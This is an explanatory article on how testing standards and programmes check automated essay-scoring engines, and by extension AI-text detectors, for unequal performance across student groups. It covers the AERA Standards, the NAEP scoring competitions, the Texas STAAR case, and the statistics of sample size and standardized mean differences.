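# Subgroup performance requirements for automated scoring in educational testing, and their use for AI-text detectors

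## Machine scoring, human ratings and fairness between groups

Subgroup performance requirements oblige a testing programme to show that its scoring software works equally well for different groups of test takers, such as students who are still learning English, students with a disability, or speakers of a particular first language, before it relies on the scores. *Digital Module 18* (Lottridge, Burkhardt and Boyer, 2020), a training course for measurement specialists, defines automated scoring as the use of computer algorithms to score open-ended questions by mimicking human scoring. Schools and universities now also run student writing through AI-text detectors. There is a similar question about whether these detectors work equally well for different groups, and an error can lead to an accusation of cheating.

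A multiple-choice question can be scored with an answer key, but scoring a constructed response, which is an answer the test taker writes or speaks, takes judgement. ETS, the American organisation behind the GRE and TOEFL admissions tests, counts anything from a single written word to the design of a laboratory experiment as a constructed response. Traditionally, trained raters score these responses, and the scores they give are called human ratings. The testing programme writes a scoring guide (a rubric) describing what earns each score, trains the raters on sample responses, checks that they can apply the guide, and monitors them as they work.

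A scoring engine is software that assigns scores to constructed responses. Testing programmes adopt engines mainly because they are faster and cheaper than people. In the spring 2024 reading and language arts tests in STAAR, the Texas state school testing programme, the engine alone scored about 72 per cent of 9.69 million responses, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*. Human raters scored the rest: a random sample of roughly a tenth, responses that the software flagged as unusual, and responses where the engine's score seemed least likely to match an expert's. The agency's spokesperson said that scoring essays by hand would cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year (Menchaca, 2026, *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*).

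Schools' requests for rescoring of written reading answers rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 64,489 in spring 2026, and the state raised more than 13,300 reading scores after the 2026 reviews. Computers had given 58 per cent of the scores that went up, and people had given 42 per cent, although people score only about a quarter of the answers. These percentages do not show whether computers or people score more accurately, because schools choose which answers to send back and, under the 2024 design, many of the hardest answers went to people.

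### How an engine arrives at a score

McCaffrey, Casabianca and colleagues (2021), in *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring*, a guide from ETS, divide the process into two steps. One algorithm extracts information from the response, in the form of numbers known as features. A second algorithm turns the features into a score. ETS's essay engine, e-rater, has features for grammar, usage, spelling and capitalisation, organisation and vocabulary, among others. In the simplest version of the second step the score is a weighted sum:

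predicted rating = w₀ + w₁ × grammar + w₂ × organisation + w₃ × vocabulary + …

Developers estimate the weights from a training set of responses that people have already rated. They use regression, a statistical procedure that finds the weights that bring the predictions closest to the human ratings, usually by minimizing the average squared error. They then check the engine on rated responses kept out of the training set. In Texas, they held back 15 per cent.

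Software can score responses without applying the scoring guide. The Center for Assessment's *Balancing Skepticism and Utility in Machine Scoring* identifies this as one source of scepticism about machine scoring. Programmes presume that a rater matches the response to the scoring rules directly, whereas a machine typically uses whatever features and weights best approximate the scores that people gave. A feature can get a large weight because it tends to accompany good writing, even if it is not part of what makes the writing good.

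Many engines no longer use hand-designed features. Developers can fine-tune a language model, which means taking a model already trained on a large body of general text and training it further on rated responses. The model's internal numerical representation of the text then replaces the measures of grammar and vocabulary. Developers can also prompt a large language model without further training, by giving it the scoring guide, the response and perhaps a few scored examples, and asking for a score. Setting up a prompted model may require very few human ratings, but checking it requires as many as checking any other engine.

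A scoring model's design affects how easily a reviewer can trace an unfair result. If the model has ten weighted features, the reviewer can check whether each one belongs in the score. Madnani, Loukina and colleagues (2017), in *Building Better Open-Source Tools to Support Fairness in Automated Scoring*, point out that this is impractical for a model with hundreds of thousands of small features, because nobody can map them back to the skills under test. Language models are even harder to review this way. A prompted model also carries associations from its original training text, so a bias in its scores need not have come from any rater.

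Texas officials have stressed that their engine differs from generative AI such as ChatGPT because it does not "learn" from one response to the next. This distinction is weak, since a deployed language model does not change between responses either unless its developers retrain it. The Texas engine's developers also retrained theirs partway through the 2024 testing period, using responses from that spring. For fairness, the features of a text that affect an engine's scores matter more than the type of software it is.

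### Two raters and a true score

Suppose two trained raters score an essay on a scale from 1 to 5, and one gives it a 3 and the other a 4. Neither has necessarily made a mistake, since the essay may sit near the border between the two descriptions in the scoring guide. If every possible trained rater scored the essay, and 60 per cent chose 3 and 40 per cent chose 4, the average would be 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 4 = 3.4. This average is the essay's true score. No programme can collect all possible ratings, so nobody observes the true score, but statisticians can use a sample of essays with two ratings each to estimate how much true scores vary across essays.

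Raters routinely disagree in this way. Texas raters gave essays separate marks for ideas (0 to 3) and for conventions such as spelling and grammar (0 to 2). On these short scales, two raters gave the same mark about 60 to 74 per cent of the time, depending on the school grade and which quality they were marking.

So an engine that gave the example essay 3.4 would match neither rater and still be exactly right, which is one reason why a raw count of matches is a crude test of an engine. Another reason concerns groups. McCaffrey and colleagues explain that if a programme assigns raters to essays at random, the differences between two raters can line up with characteristics of the test takers only by chance. A harsh rater is as likely to get one student's essay as another's. Differences between an engine and a rater can line up with those characteristics systematically, because the engine applies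 the same rule to everyone and that rule may suit some writers worse than others. For example, two raters might disagree on 30 per cent of essays, in both directions and across all kinds of students, while an engine also disagrees with the raters on 30 per cent, but mostly by marking down English learners. The agreement rates would be identical, but only the engine would put English learners at a disadvantage.

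Human ratings are still an imperfect standard. If most raters undervalue essays in a certain dialect, their ratings will agree with one another, and the true score, which is an average of ratings, will contain the same error. An engine trained on those ratings will tend to reproduce the error, so comparing its scores with the raters' will not reveal the problem.

### A gap between groups, and a gap the scoring adds

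Whether a difference in scores is unfair depends on what the test is meant to measure. This knowledge or skill, such as reading comprehension or proficiency in English, is called the construct. Differences in scores that have some other cause are called construct-irrelevant variance. A clear example is the effect of the computer's screen resolution, which changed scores on some tests in research cited by Madnani and colleagues. Other cases depend on the construct. Poor spelling should lower scores on a test of written English but probably not on a science test. On a test of English comprehension, people whose first language uses the Roman alphabet have an advantage over others, which Madnani and colleagues regard as allowable because reading the alphabet is part of the skill.

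A subgroup is a set of test takers who share a characteristic, usually gender, ethnicity, disability or first language. If an English test has a reading passage about biology, a reviewer might also want to compare biology students with everyone else.

A difference between two subgroups' average scores does not by itself prove that a test is biased, though readers often take it as proof. Groups differ in the schooling and resources they have had, and a test that measures writing accurately will reflect those differences. The scoring method can also introduce a difference of its own. The two causes call for different remedies, better teaching for the first and a better scoring engine for the second. Separating them takes four numbers, which are the average human rating and the average machine score in each of the two groups. The invented figures below are for a test in which group A supplies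 three quarters of the essays and group B one quarter.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human rating | 3.6 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Average score from the first engine | 3.6 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Average score from the second engine | 3.7 | 2.7 | 1.0 |

With the first engine, the gap between the groups is the same as in the human ratings. The second engine widens it by 0.4 points because it scores group A 0.1 points too high and group B 0.3 points too low. Testing programmes usually subtract the human average from the machine average and divide the result by a standard deviation. This gives the standardized mean difference (SMD), which can be compared between tests with different scales.

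An engine that gave both groups an average of 3.45 would remove the gap but be wrong about both groups, so equal averages are not the goal. The first engine could still be unfair. Its averages could match the raters' while it overscored weak essays and underscored strong ones within group B, and the 0.6 gap it reproduces might partly reflect the raters' prejudice. Madnani and colleagues sensibly expect some differences between groups, but hold that a difference large enough to have practical consequences still needs investigation.

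An engine can add a gap between groups by relying heavily on one feature, and essay length is the standard example. Length correlates with human ratings in almost any training set because better writers tend to write more, and fluency is a legitimate part of writing skill. But if the engine gives length a lot of weight, a group whose members write shorter essays of the same quality will lose points. An engine can also add a gap by leaving out something that human raters may reward, such as a well-constructed argument. A group that is relatively strong in argument and weak in grammar will then score worse with the engine than with human raters. The training set can also cause a gap, because a group with few essays in it has little influence on the weights.

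### How an overall figure can conceal a small group

The second engine in the table has an average score of 0.75 × 3.7 + 0.25 × 2.7 = 3.45 over all essays, and the average human rating is 0.75 × 3.6 + 0.25 × 3.0 = 3.45. Someone who compared only these overall averages would find no error.

Overall measures of accuracy can also hide poor performance on a small group. Suppose an engine scores 10,000 essays, 500 of them by deaf students, and gives the same score as the human rater on 72 per cent of the other students' essays but only 40 per cent of the deaf students' essays. That makes 6,840 and 200 matches, or 70.4 per cent overall, compared with 72 per cent if the engine had worked equally well for everyone. The difference of 1.6 points would attract little attention, even though the engine disagrees with the human rater on 60 per cent of the deaf students' essays. More elaborate statistics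 can hide the problem too if they are calculated only for the whole sample. One example is quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which corrects for chance agreement and penalises large disagreements most.

Training makes this worse because it usually minimises average error. Suppose a change to the engine in this example raised the match rate for the large group by one percentage point and halved it for the deaf students. The engine would gain 95 matches and lose 100, so its overall match rate would barely change. If the gain for the majority were slightly larger, the overall rate would rise despite the deaf students' loss. Detecting that loss requires calculating the results for each group separately, as professional standards expect, although results for very small groups may be too unreliable to be of much use.

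### The same question for AI-text detectors

A detector is software that estimates whether an AI model wrote a text. It typically produces a number and flags the text if that number exceeds a threshold chosen by the vendor or the institution. Detection concerns who or what wrote the text, so there is no scoring guide and no true score in the sense above. The main quantity of interest is the false positive rate, the share of human-written texts that the detector labels as AI-generated. The reasoning about groups still applies. If one group of students has more texts flagged than another, its members may have used AI more often, or the detector may more often mistake their own writing for a machine's. The number of flags alone is not enough to determine which. A detector responds to patterns in wording, and some of those patterns may be more common among people writing in a second language.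 As in scoring, the overall rate can hide a difference between groups. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of human-written texts from 95 per cent of writers and 10.5 per cent of those from the remaining 5 per cent. If everyone submits the same number of such texts, the overall false positive rate is exactly 1 per cent.

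## What testing standards require before a scoring engine is used

In the United States, the expectation that a testing programme will check its scoring engine group by group comes mainly from the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by the American Educational Research Association (AERA), the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME). These professional bodies do not regulate testing, and nobody needs their permission to sell or use a test. But state officials, contractors and federal reviewers treat the book as the reference for good practice, so a programme that departs from it is expected to explain why.

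Other documents add detail, and some are more enforceable than others. Most are professional norms, which a programme can ignore at some risk to its reputation. Some have become contract terms, and a vendor that breaks them may not get paid. The US Department of Education also ran two competitions that required a fairness analysis for entry.

### The 2014 Standards

Standard 3.8 of the current edition, published in 2014, covers constructed responses. *Establishing Standards of Best Practice in Automated Scoring* (Wood, Yao and colleagues, 2021) quotes the standard, which calls for test developers and users to provide "evidence of the validity of score interpretations for relevant subgroups". Validity means how well the evidence supports interpreting a score as intended, for example as a measure of writing skill. The standard ties the evidence to the intended uses of the scores, so a study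 done for a practice test would not establish whether the same engine is fit for a graduation exam.

The guidance on software is in the comment printed under the standard, which says that scoring algorithms "need to be reviewed for potential sources of bias" and that the precision and validity of automated scores "should be evaluated for all relevant subgroups of the intended population". For human raters, the comment calls for subgroup figures on precision and accuracy only "where sample sizes permit". The sentence on automated scoring has no such exception, so read literally, it is stricter for software than for people. Even so, a programme with eleven deaf test takers can learn little about the precision of their scores.

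Under Standard 4.19, a developer who uses an algorithm to score complex responses should document what responses at each score level look like and the theoretical and empirical grounds for using the algorithm. Under Standard 6.8, the developer should also document the algorithm's accuracy. A vendor that calls its engine proprietary and supplies only an overall agreement rate therefore falls short of Standards 3.8 and 4.19.

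Standard 3.8 does not specify which subgroups are relevant, how large a difference is tolerable, or what a programme must do when it finds one. A programme that found its engine underscored English learners and published that finding would meet the standard's literal requirement. The more general treatment of fairness elsewhere in the book would determine whether the programme could keep using the engine.

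That treatment is fairly recent. Anne Davidson's *Evolving Expectations for Fairness in Testing* (Center for Assessment, 2025) compares the last two editions. The 1999 edition presented fairness as a disputed question of values and public policy, and so as mostly outside the test developer's job. The 2014 edition made it a foundation of testing alongside validity and reliability. In Davidson's summary, a fair test measures the same construct for everyone, gives scores that mean the same thing for everyone, and neither helps nor hinders people because of personal characteristics irrelevant to the construct.

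A revised edition of the 2014 Standards is in preparation but has not appeared. In June 2024, AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024) named the people who will write it. At AERA's 2026 annual meeting, an AERA and NCME session updated members on the chapters about operations, including scoring, for which the committee has proposed major changes. *Results of NCME Survey on Revisions to the 2014 Standards* lists coverage of AI, machine learning and automation among members' requests. Meanwhile, programmes continue to use the 2014 edition. For example, Smarter Balanced's *Chapter 3 Test Fairness* cites it in the 2025–26 technical report of a group of states that share tests. That edition dates from before anyone scored essays by prompting a large language model, so an evaluator has to work out how a sentence about "scoring algorithms" applies to a model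 that another company trained and may replace.

### Turning the expectation into a set of checks

Someone who accepts Standard 3.8 still has to decide what evidence to collect. The usual starting point is Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, written when all three worked at ETS. They set out five areas of evidence:

- **Fit between engine and test.** The features that the engine measures should correspond to the scoring guide, and the tasks should be of a kind that it can score.
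- **Agreement with human ratings.** This includes a check that the raters agree well enough with one another to serve as a yardstick.
- **Associations with independent measures.** Machine scores should relate to results on, say, other sections of the test in much the same way as human ratings do.
- **Generalisability.** A student's machine score should hold up when the task or the test form changes.
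- **Consequences for the population and for subgroups.**

Subgroup testing largely means repeating the other checks for each group. According to the passages that Wood and colleagues quote, the evaluator compares average machine and human scores within each group and measures how closely the two sets of scores correlate. The evaluator then checks whether machine scores are as stable across tasks for that group as for others, and how well they predict a second rater's score or some outside measure. Finally, the evaluator examines the decisions that people make with the scores, where Williamson and colleagues think group differences show most plainly. For example, if many members of a group score just above a pass mark, an engine that lowers the group's average by a trivial amount could still cause many of them to fail.

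Williamson and colleagues treat a large subgroup difference as a sign of a possible problem with the scoring model, which should then be investigated. They set a stricter threshold for subgroups (0.10 standard deviations) than for the whole population (0.15), but exceeding it does not by itself disqualify the engine.

They also wrote their specific guidelines for high-stakes tests in which the engine works alongside a human rater, a condition that matters more now than it did in 2012. If a programme averages a human and a machine score, an engine that marks a group down by 0.3 points lowers the group's final scores by 0.15. In Texas, the engine alone scored most responses in spring 2024, and the same error would lower the group's scores on those responses by the full 0.3 points. A tolerance chosen for averaged scores may therefore be too loose for an engine that works alone.

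ETS later published a much longer guide, which it reissued as a research report in 2022. In it, McCaffrey and colleagues say that scoring, whether by a person or a machine, should neither advantage nor disadvantage any test taker or group. They hold that there is generally no single acceptable threshold, that no one set of subgroups suits every test, and that the guide should be applied with professional judgement, not as a checklist. They also accept that some practices will not be feasible for some tests.

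The guide lets a programme choose its own threshold, which a vendor could abuse, but it requires the programme to justify the choice by what the test measures, how people will use the scores, and what harm a wrong score could do. A vendor's report that gives a threshold without this justification has a real gap, even if the engine meets the threshold.

In a review for the testing company ACT, Wood and colleagues condensed 16 standards documents, research papers and programme reports into ten standards. One reads, "Scores produced by [automated scoring] should demonstrate fairness for all populations." On its face, this is the most demanding sentence in any of these documents, because it applies to the scores themselves and not just to evidence. The accompanying explanation is milder. A larger difference between human and machine averages for one group "indicates possible bias", and the engine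 "might not be appropriate" if the difference passes a specified limit. Wood and colleagues also warn against using features that are irrelevant to the construct, especially those that could favour one group.

International guidance is more general. Wood and colleagues report that, under the International Test Commission's voluntary 2006 guidelines on computer-based testing, developers should document what a test measures, ensure that computer-based tests meet current technical standards, and show that the computer and paper versions are equivalent where both exist. In 2022 the commission and the Association of Test Publishers, the industry's trade body, issued joint guidelines on technology-based assessment, which are also voluntary and have separate chapters on scoring and on fairness and accessibility.

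Testing companies have also written standards for themselves. In 2023 Duolingo published responsible-AI standards for its English test, covering validity and reliability, fairness, privacy and security, and accountability and transparency. ETS has similar principles for AI in assessment, including fairness and reducing bias. A university that accepts the scores can cite these standards when it challenges a company, but the company wrote them and decides whether it has met them. Much of the literature on automated scoring has a milder form of this problem. ETS builds engines, and Susan Lottridge, who co-wrote the ACT review with three others, later led prize-winning entries for the scoring vendor Cambium Assessment in the federal reading competition. These experts know the subject best, but they are unlikely to write a rule that their own engines would fail.

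### How a norm becomes a contract term

Much state testing in the United States is done under contract, and a contract can turn a standard's recommendations into requirements. The document written most directly for this setting is the *Operational Best Practices for Statewide Large-Scale Assessment Programs* (2013). Buyers and sellers of tests wrote it together, through the Council of Chief State School Officers, which represents the heads of state education departments, and the Association of Test Publishers. In the passages that Wood and colleagues quote, an engine that replaces human scoring has to meet the same standards of accuracy and reliability as people do on the same kind of question. The responses used to validate it should represent everything that students might submit, including different styles of writing, and the client should be able to review any analysis of scoring accuracy.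 These passages call for a representative sample but not for a separate result for each group, so a state that wants separate results should write that into the contract.

McCaffrey and colleagues address the same problem from the contractor's side. When ETS works for a client, it does not always control every part of the scoring. They advise making the practices part of the agreement when possible and explaining to the client the consequences of not complying. A client can still knowingly choose less evidence in return for a lower price or an earlier date.

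In a 2014 study for Smarter Balanced, the contractor McGraw-Hill Education CTB adapted the limits published by Williamson and colleagues. It kept the limit for subgroups but tightened the one for the whole population from 0.15 to 0.12, because an engine that is already off for everyone is more likely to exceed the limit for some group. CTB checked the whole population first and reasoned that if an engine failed there, its performance on subgroups might be "less relevant". That is sensible if the failing engine is dropped, but it would be a poor reason to skip the subgroup analysis of an engine that the programme intends to repair and use.

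### The NAEP competitions

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests samples of American school students and reports results for groups, never for individuals. A scoring engine that scored one group too low would therefore distort the results NAEP publishes. The National Center for Education Statistics, the federal agency that runs the tests, held competitions on reading questions in 2021 and mathematics questions in 2023 to find out whether software could take over some of the scoring from people.

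In the reading competition, teams built engines to score answers to 20 questions from 2017, and could also try to score two further questions without any rated answers to train on. The rules, which the organisers posted online as NAEP-AS-Challenge, required a technical report along with the predicted scores. A panel first judged the report on transparency, explainability and fairness. The fairness section had to include an analysis to "ensure that models perform the same for different sub-populations", but the rules set no numerical threshold for "the same". A team whose report fell short got feedback and up to 14 days to submit a better one. If the second report also fell short, the judges rejected the entry. They ranked the remaining entries only by average quadratic weighted kappa, so the results of the fairness analysis did not affect a team's rank.

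According to NAGB's *Committee on Standards, Design and Methodology* (2023), a briefing for the board that sets policy for NAEP, 25 teams registered, 15 finished, and the judges eliminated three for not meeting the acceptance criteria. Those criteria also covered transparency and explainability, so the three teams may have been eliminated for reasons other than fairness.

In announcing the results, the organisers said the winners were chosen for accuracy and for "lack of bias observed in their predictions", which went further than the published ranking rule. For the prize-winning engines trained on the 20 questions, they compared gaps by race and by gender with the gaps in the human scores and found only small changes, all "well-within the 0.15 difference that is generally accepted for operational use". But 0.15 is Williamson and colleagues' limit for the whole population, and their limit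 for subgroups is stricter. The organisers also gave a grand prize and a runner-up award for the two questions without training answers. The best of these entries fell 0.314 short of the agreement between human raters, compared with 0.018 for the top engine on the other questions. The organisers published no fairness analysis for this part of the competition because the scores were so inaccurate, which suggests that meeting a subgroup limit was not a condition of winning.

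The charts left out English learners. A later summary, the Institute of Education Sciences' *NAEP Math Item Automated Scoring Data Challenge Results* (2023), reported "significant bias" for them on some of the reading questions. It did not name the entries concerned, so the problem may or may not have affected the winners, and it added that checks before any real use would detect such bias. The National Academies' *A Pragmatic Future for NAEP* (2022) had noted some evidence that machine scores match human ones less well for English learners. Press coverage reflected the published charts. The Hechinger Report's *A smarter robo-grader* reported that Black and Hispanic students fared no worse with the algorithms than with human scorers, but pointed out that the human scores might themselves be biased. If a requirement to analyse "sub-populations" does not list them, an important group can be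 left out of the published results without anyone breaking a rule.

The mathematics competition did set a numerical limit on bias. In *Automated Scoring of Constructed Response Items in Math Assessment*, Morris, Holmes and colleagues (2024) describe Vanderbilt University's entry, one of two grand prize winners. They report that the goals for teams were to come within 0.05 of the agreement between human raters on every question and to avoid bias, defined as a standardized mean difference above 0.10 between any pair of groups by race, sex or use of accommodations (such as extra time). The judges again read the technical reports first, then examined accuracy and bias in the predictions of entries that had passed that review.

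Neither goal was probably a strict pass mark. The Vanderbilt engine won despite meeting the accuracy goal on only nine of the ten questions. The subgroup goal may have been just as flexible, but the outcome did not test this, because the Institute of Education Sciences reported no substantive differences for English learners, for students with special education plans, or by race or sex. The institute concluded that decisions about automated scoring should be made question by question, with a fairness analysis each time. Winning did not guarantee a NAEP contract, since under the reading competition's rules the department would award those separately.

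### What gives a norm force

Most of these documents require a programme to gather evidence and give reasons, but they do not require an engine to perform equally well for every group. A programme can find a difference, explain why it tolerates it, and stay within the norms. The pressure to do even this much depends on who reads the explanation.

The first readers are often a technical advisory committee, a small panel of outside measurement experts that a state or testing company consults. Its advice is usually not binding, but its members tend to know the literature well, and a state that overrules them may have to explain why when others later examine the record.

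State tests also face federal review. The Elementary and Secondary Education Act, the main federal law on schools, requires a state's tests to be consistent with nationally recognised professional and technical testing standards. Davidson notes that the *Standards* influenced the testing provisions in the last two versions of that law. The Department of Education enforces the requirement through peer review, in which outside experts read the evidence a state submits. In the department's guide for states, the examples of suitable evidence on machine scoring include rates of agreement between machine and human scores for different groups of students. This review brings a voluntary norm close to a legal duty, although the reviewers still judge the quality of a state's evidence. Private admissions tests and classroom writing tools do not go through this review.

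Courts are a more distant threat. In *GI Forum v. Texas Education Agency* (2000), Mexican American and Black students challenged the Texas graduation test. The federal court agreed that the test had a significant adverse impact on minority students, but upheld it after accepting the state's evidence that it was valid for a legitimate educational purpose. A year later, the Supreme Court ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* that private individuals could not sue to enforce the federal regulations against unintended racial disparities, which left enforcement to government agencies. A subgroup study is useful to a testing programme partly because it provides evidence to present if the test is challenged. The EU's AI Act instead regulates some educational uses of AI directly.

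### Whether to set a firm limit

*Machines Imitating Humans*, from the American education research organisation WestEd, argues for checking each student group against a set threshold, so that a good overall figure cannot hide a poor one for a particular group. Fixing the threshold in advance also prevents anyone from adjusting it after seeing the results. Without a fixed threshold, a vendor that finds a difference of 0.18 for English learners can nearly always think of a reason why it is acceptable on that test, and a state official with no statistical training will struggle to challenge that reason. A threshold also lets a state compare two bids, or this year's engine with last year's.

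McCaffrey and colleagues argue, however, that the tolerable difference depends on how the score is used. A gap that hardly matters in feedback on a practice essay could keep students from graduating if the same engine scored an exit exam. Chance alone can also push an unbiased engine over a fixed limit. Suppose an engine has no bias, and its scores correlate at 0.75 with human ratings that are equally spread out. In a group of 25 students, the average machine and human scores will still differ by more than 0.10 standard deviations about half the time. In a group of 400, this will happen about once in 200 tries. A rigid rule would therefore reject sound engines because of chance differences in the smallest groups, and a programme could pass by leaving those groups out of the analysis. Passing also does not prove that an engine is fair, since similar averages can hide errors within a group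 and the human ratings may themselves be unfair.

These objections count against using a limit as an automatic verdict, but much less against using it as Williamson and colleagues did, to trigger an investigation. In practice, people come to treat the limit as a verdict anyway. Wood and colleagues list overall limits taken from the 2012 framework and other studies, and describe models that meet them as "considered appropriate for operational use". The NAEP organisers used almost the same words about their winners. A programme can guard against this by naming its groups and limits before it sees any results and requiring a written explanation whenever a group crosses a limit. For groups too small to judge, it can report that the evidence is inconclusive instead of recording a pass.

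## Choosing the groups, the sample and the human ratings

Before computing any results, an evaluator has to choose the groups, sample the responses and decide whose ratings to treat as correct. A poor choice can make a biased engine look fair, and a better statistic will not reveal the mistake.

### Which groups to compare

The groups to compare depend on the test. A state school test usually needs separate results by ethnicity, gender, disability, family income and English-learner status. On an English test for university applicants, nearly everyone is still learning English, so first language and country are more informative. McCaffrey and colleagues also mention test centres and differences in teaching as possible groupings.

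A group may be worth including because its members have a lot to lose from a wrong score, because they have been treated unfairly in the past, or because there is a specific reason to expect the engine to misjudge their answers. For example, some students with disabilities dictate their answers to speech-recognition software, which makes few spelling mistakes but may leave out punctuation or insert the wrong word. An engine trained mostly on typed answers could misjudge dictated ones. A category as broad as "students with disabilities" might hide this problem, because it would also include typed answers from students with other disabilities, such as hearing impairments.

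Schools remove the English-learner label once a student becomes proficient, so the group keeps losing its strongest writers. To find out how the engine handles traces of another language in good writing, an evaluator also has to look at former English learners.

McCaffrey and colleagues ask programmes to document which groups they considered and why, which analyses they plan, and the smallest sample they will accept. A written list makes it easier to notice an omission, such as the absence of English learners from the charts for the NAEP reading competition.

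### Crossing one characteristic with another

A result for all English learners can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose an engine overscores 150 English learners whose first language is Spanish by 0.10 standard deviations, and underscores 50 whose first language is Vietnamese by 0.30. The average error for the 200 students is (150 × 0.10 − 50 × 0.30) / 200 = 0. Reporting results for English learners separately by first language or ethnicity would expose both errors.

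Groups shrink quickly when characteristics are combined. Six ethnic categories, two genders, and yes-or-no records of disability and English-learner status make 48 combinations. A sample of 2,000 responses would average about 42 per combination, and many combinations would have only a few responses.

Testing so many groups also produces false alarms. If an engine treats all 48 groups alike, and the evaluator applies a test with a 5 per cent error rate to each, two or three groups will look biased by chance. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged groups by requiring stronger evidence. If only one group stands out, the evaluator flags it only if an unbiased engine would produce so large a gap less than about once in 1,000 tries. Small groups rarely provide evidence that strong,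 so the correction makes a real bias against them easier to miss. Where a flag leads only to an investigation, a few false alarms are probably less harmful than a missed bias.

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) replaces a single threshold for all groups with two tests, one for large groups and one for small groups defined by more than one characteristic. Both tests account for the greater uncertainty of results from fewer people. They check whether groups receive favourable decisions at equal rates, so they would suit pass rates better than average scores, though equal pass rates are not always the right goal.

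A sensible compromise is to choose a few combinations of groups in advance and give a reason for each. English learners split by first language are a good choice, because different first languages affect a student's English differently. The evaluator can still look at other combinations, but should treat any surprising result as tentative until it has been checked on new data.

### A separate sample, with extra responses from small groups

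The engine should be evaluated on responses that were not used to build it, because an engine usually makes smaller errors on its training set than on new responses. If a developer tries ten versions on the evaluation sample and keeps the one with the smallest gap between groups, part of that version's advantage will be luck, so McCaffrey and colleagues reserve the evaluation sample for the final version. If the developer of a prompted language model used rated responses to refine the prompt, those responses should also be kept out of the evaluation sample. If each student wrote several responses, all of a student's responses should go into either the training set or the evaluation sample, so that the engine is not tested on writers whose work was used to train it.

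The sample should also resemble the responses the engine will score in use. Developers often train and test engines on trial questions that do not count towards students' scores, and some students put little effort into them. McCaffrey and colleagues warn against generalising from such answers to a real test. They also advise checking that older data still match the current test takers.

In *Investigating Sampling Impacts on an LLM-Based AI Scoring Approach*, Zhang, Johnson and Ruan (2024) of ETS used 13 short-answer questions from a state science test, each with about 2,500 responses. They set aside 40 per cent of the responses to each question for evaluation, aiming for at least 100 from the smallest group. They still had fewer than 100 responses from Asian students on five questions, and only 75 on one of them. Black, American Indian and Pacific Islander students each made up less than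 4 per cent of test takers, so the researchers combined them with students of two or more races and others. The average for this combined group cannot show how the engine scores Black students in particular.

Oversampling, or drawing more responses from a small group than its share of the population, can avoid this problem if the programme has enough responses to draw from. To get 200 responses from a group that makes up 4 per cent of test takers, a programme would need a random sample of about 5,000. Drawing 200 directly from the group saves most of that rating work. WestEd recommends planning for oversampling so that every group has enough responses to analyse. McCaffrey and colleagues note that programmes can also oversample rare scores. This matters for English learners, who may have few responses with top ratings, because an engine could score their average work accurately and still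 score their best work too low.

An evaluator who oversamples a group has to weight each response by the number of test takers it represents when calculating overall results. Suppose a group makes up 5 per cent of test takers but half of the sample, and the engine underscores it by 0.20 standard deviations while scoring everyone else correctly. The average error is −0.10 without weighting and −0.01 with it, and the weighted figure is the error across all test takers. If the evaluator also oversampled high scores within the group, the group's own average needs weighting too.

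Oversampling small groups for training, by contrast, is meant to give them more influence on the engine. McCaffrey and colleagues warn that it may improve fairness but somewhat reduce accuracy across the whole population. Zhang and colleagues tested the idea by training some models on equal numbers from their four groups and others on a simple random sample about twice as large. The balanced training sets neither improved nor worsened fairness overall, although they seemed to help in a few of the worst cases. Results by group are therefore still needed when a vendor says it balanced its training data.

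### How many responses a group needs

How precisely a sample can estimate the SMD, the standardized gap between the machine and human averages, depends on the number of responses, n, and on the correlation between machine and human scores, r. If the two sets of scores are equally spread out, the difference between them for a single response has a standard deviation of √(2(1 − r)). The standard error of the SMD, which is the typical size of its chance error, is that figure divided by √n. A 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the result:

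margin = 1.96 × √(2(1 − r) / n)

With r = 0.75 and n = 200, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.5 / 200), or about 0.10. Halving it to 0.05 takes roughly 770 responses, about four times as many. The table shows how this affects a programme that flags any group with an SMD beyond 0.10 in either direction.

| Responses in the group | 95 per cent margin | Chance of flagging an unbiased engine | Chance of missing a true SMD of −0.15 |
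|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | ±0.18 | 27% | 29% |
| 100 | ±0.14 | 16% | 24% |
| 200 | ±0.10 | 5% | 16% |
| 400 | ±0.07 | 0.5% | 8% |
| 770 | ±0.05 | under 0.1% | 2% |

With 60 responses, an observed SMD of zero is compatible with a true value from −0.18 to 0.18, so no result from a group this size can show that the engine is within the limit. The whole interval lies outside the limit only if the observed SMD exceeds 0.28, so most results will be inconclusive. Two hundred responses are enough to detect a large bias, but they can show that an engine is within the limit only if the observed SMD is almost exactly zero. A programme that wants to show with confidence that its engine meets the limit for a group should plan for closer to 770 responses.

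These numbers depend on the correlation within the group, which may differ from the overall one. A margin of 0.10 requires about 115 responses at a correlation of 0.85 and about 310 at 0.60. If an engine's scores correlate less strongly with human ratings for one group than for others, the programme needs a larger sample from that group to get the same margin.

Minimum group sizes set for other purposes do not solve this. According to *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026), NAEP publishes a group's average achievement only if it has at least 62 students, and the OECD's international PISA tests require 30 students from five schools. With 62 responses and a correlation of 0.75, the margin on the SMD is still about 0.18.

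### When a group is too small

A programme that cannot find more students may be able to use more work from the students it has. If 60 students each answered four questions, the evaluator has 240 responses, but these contain less information than responses from 240 different people. An engine that scores a student wrongly on one question because of their writing style will probably do the same on the next. If the errors for one student correlate at 0.2 across questions, the 240 responses are equivalent to about 150 independent ones, and the margin is 0.11. The evaluator can also combine several years if the engine and the scoring guide have not changed and the students are similar. Either kind of pooling can hide a problem with a single question, so it is worth checking whether the individual results are in the same direction.

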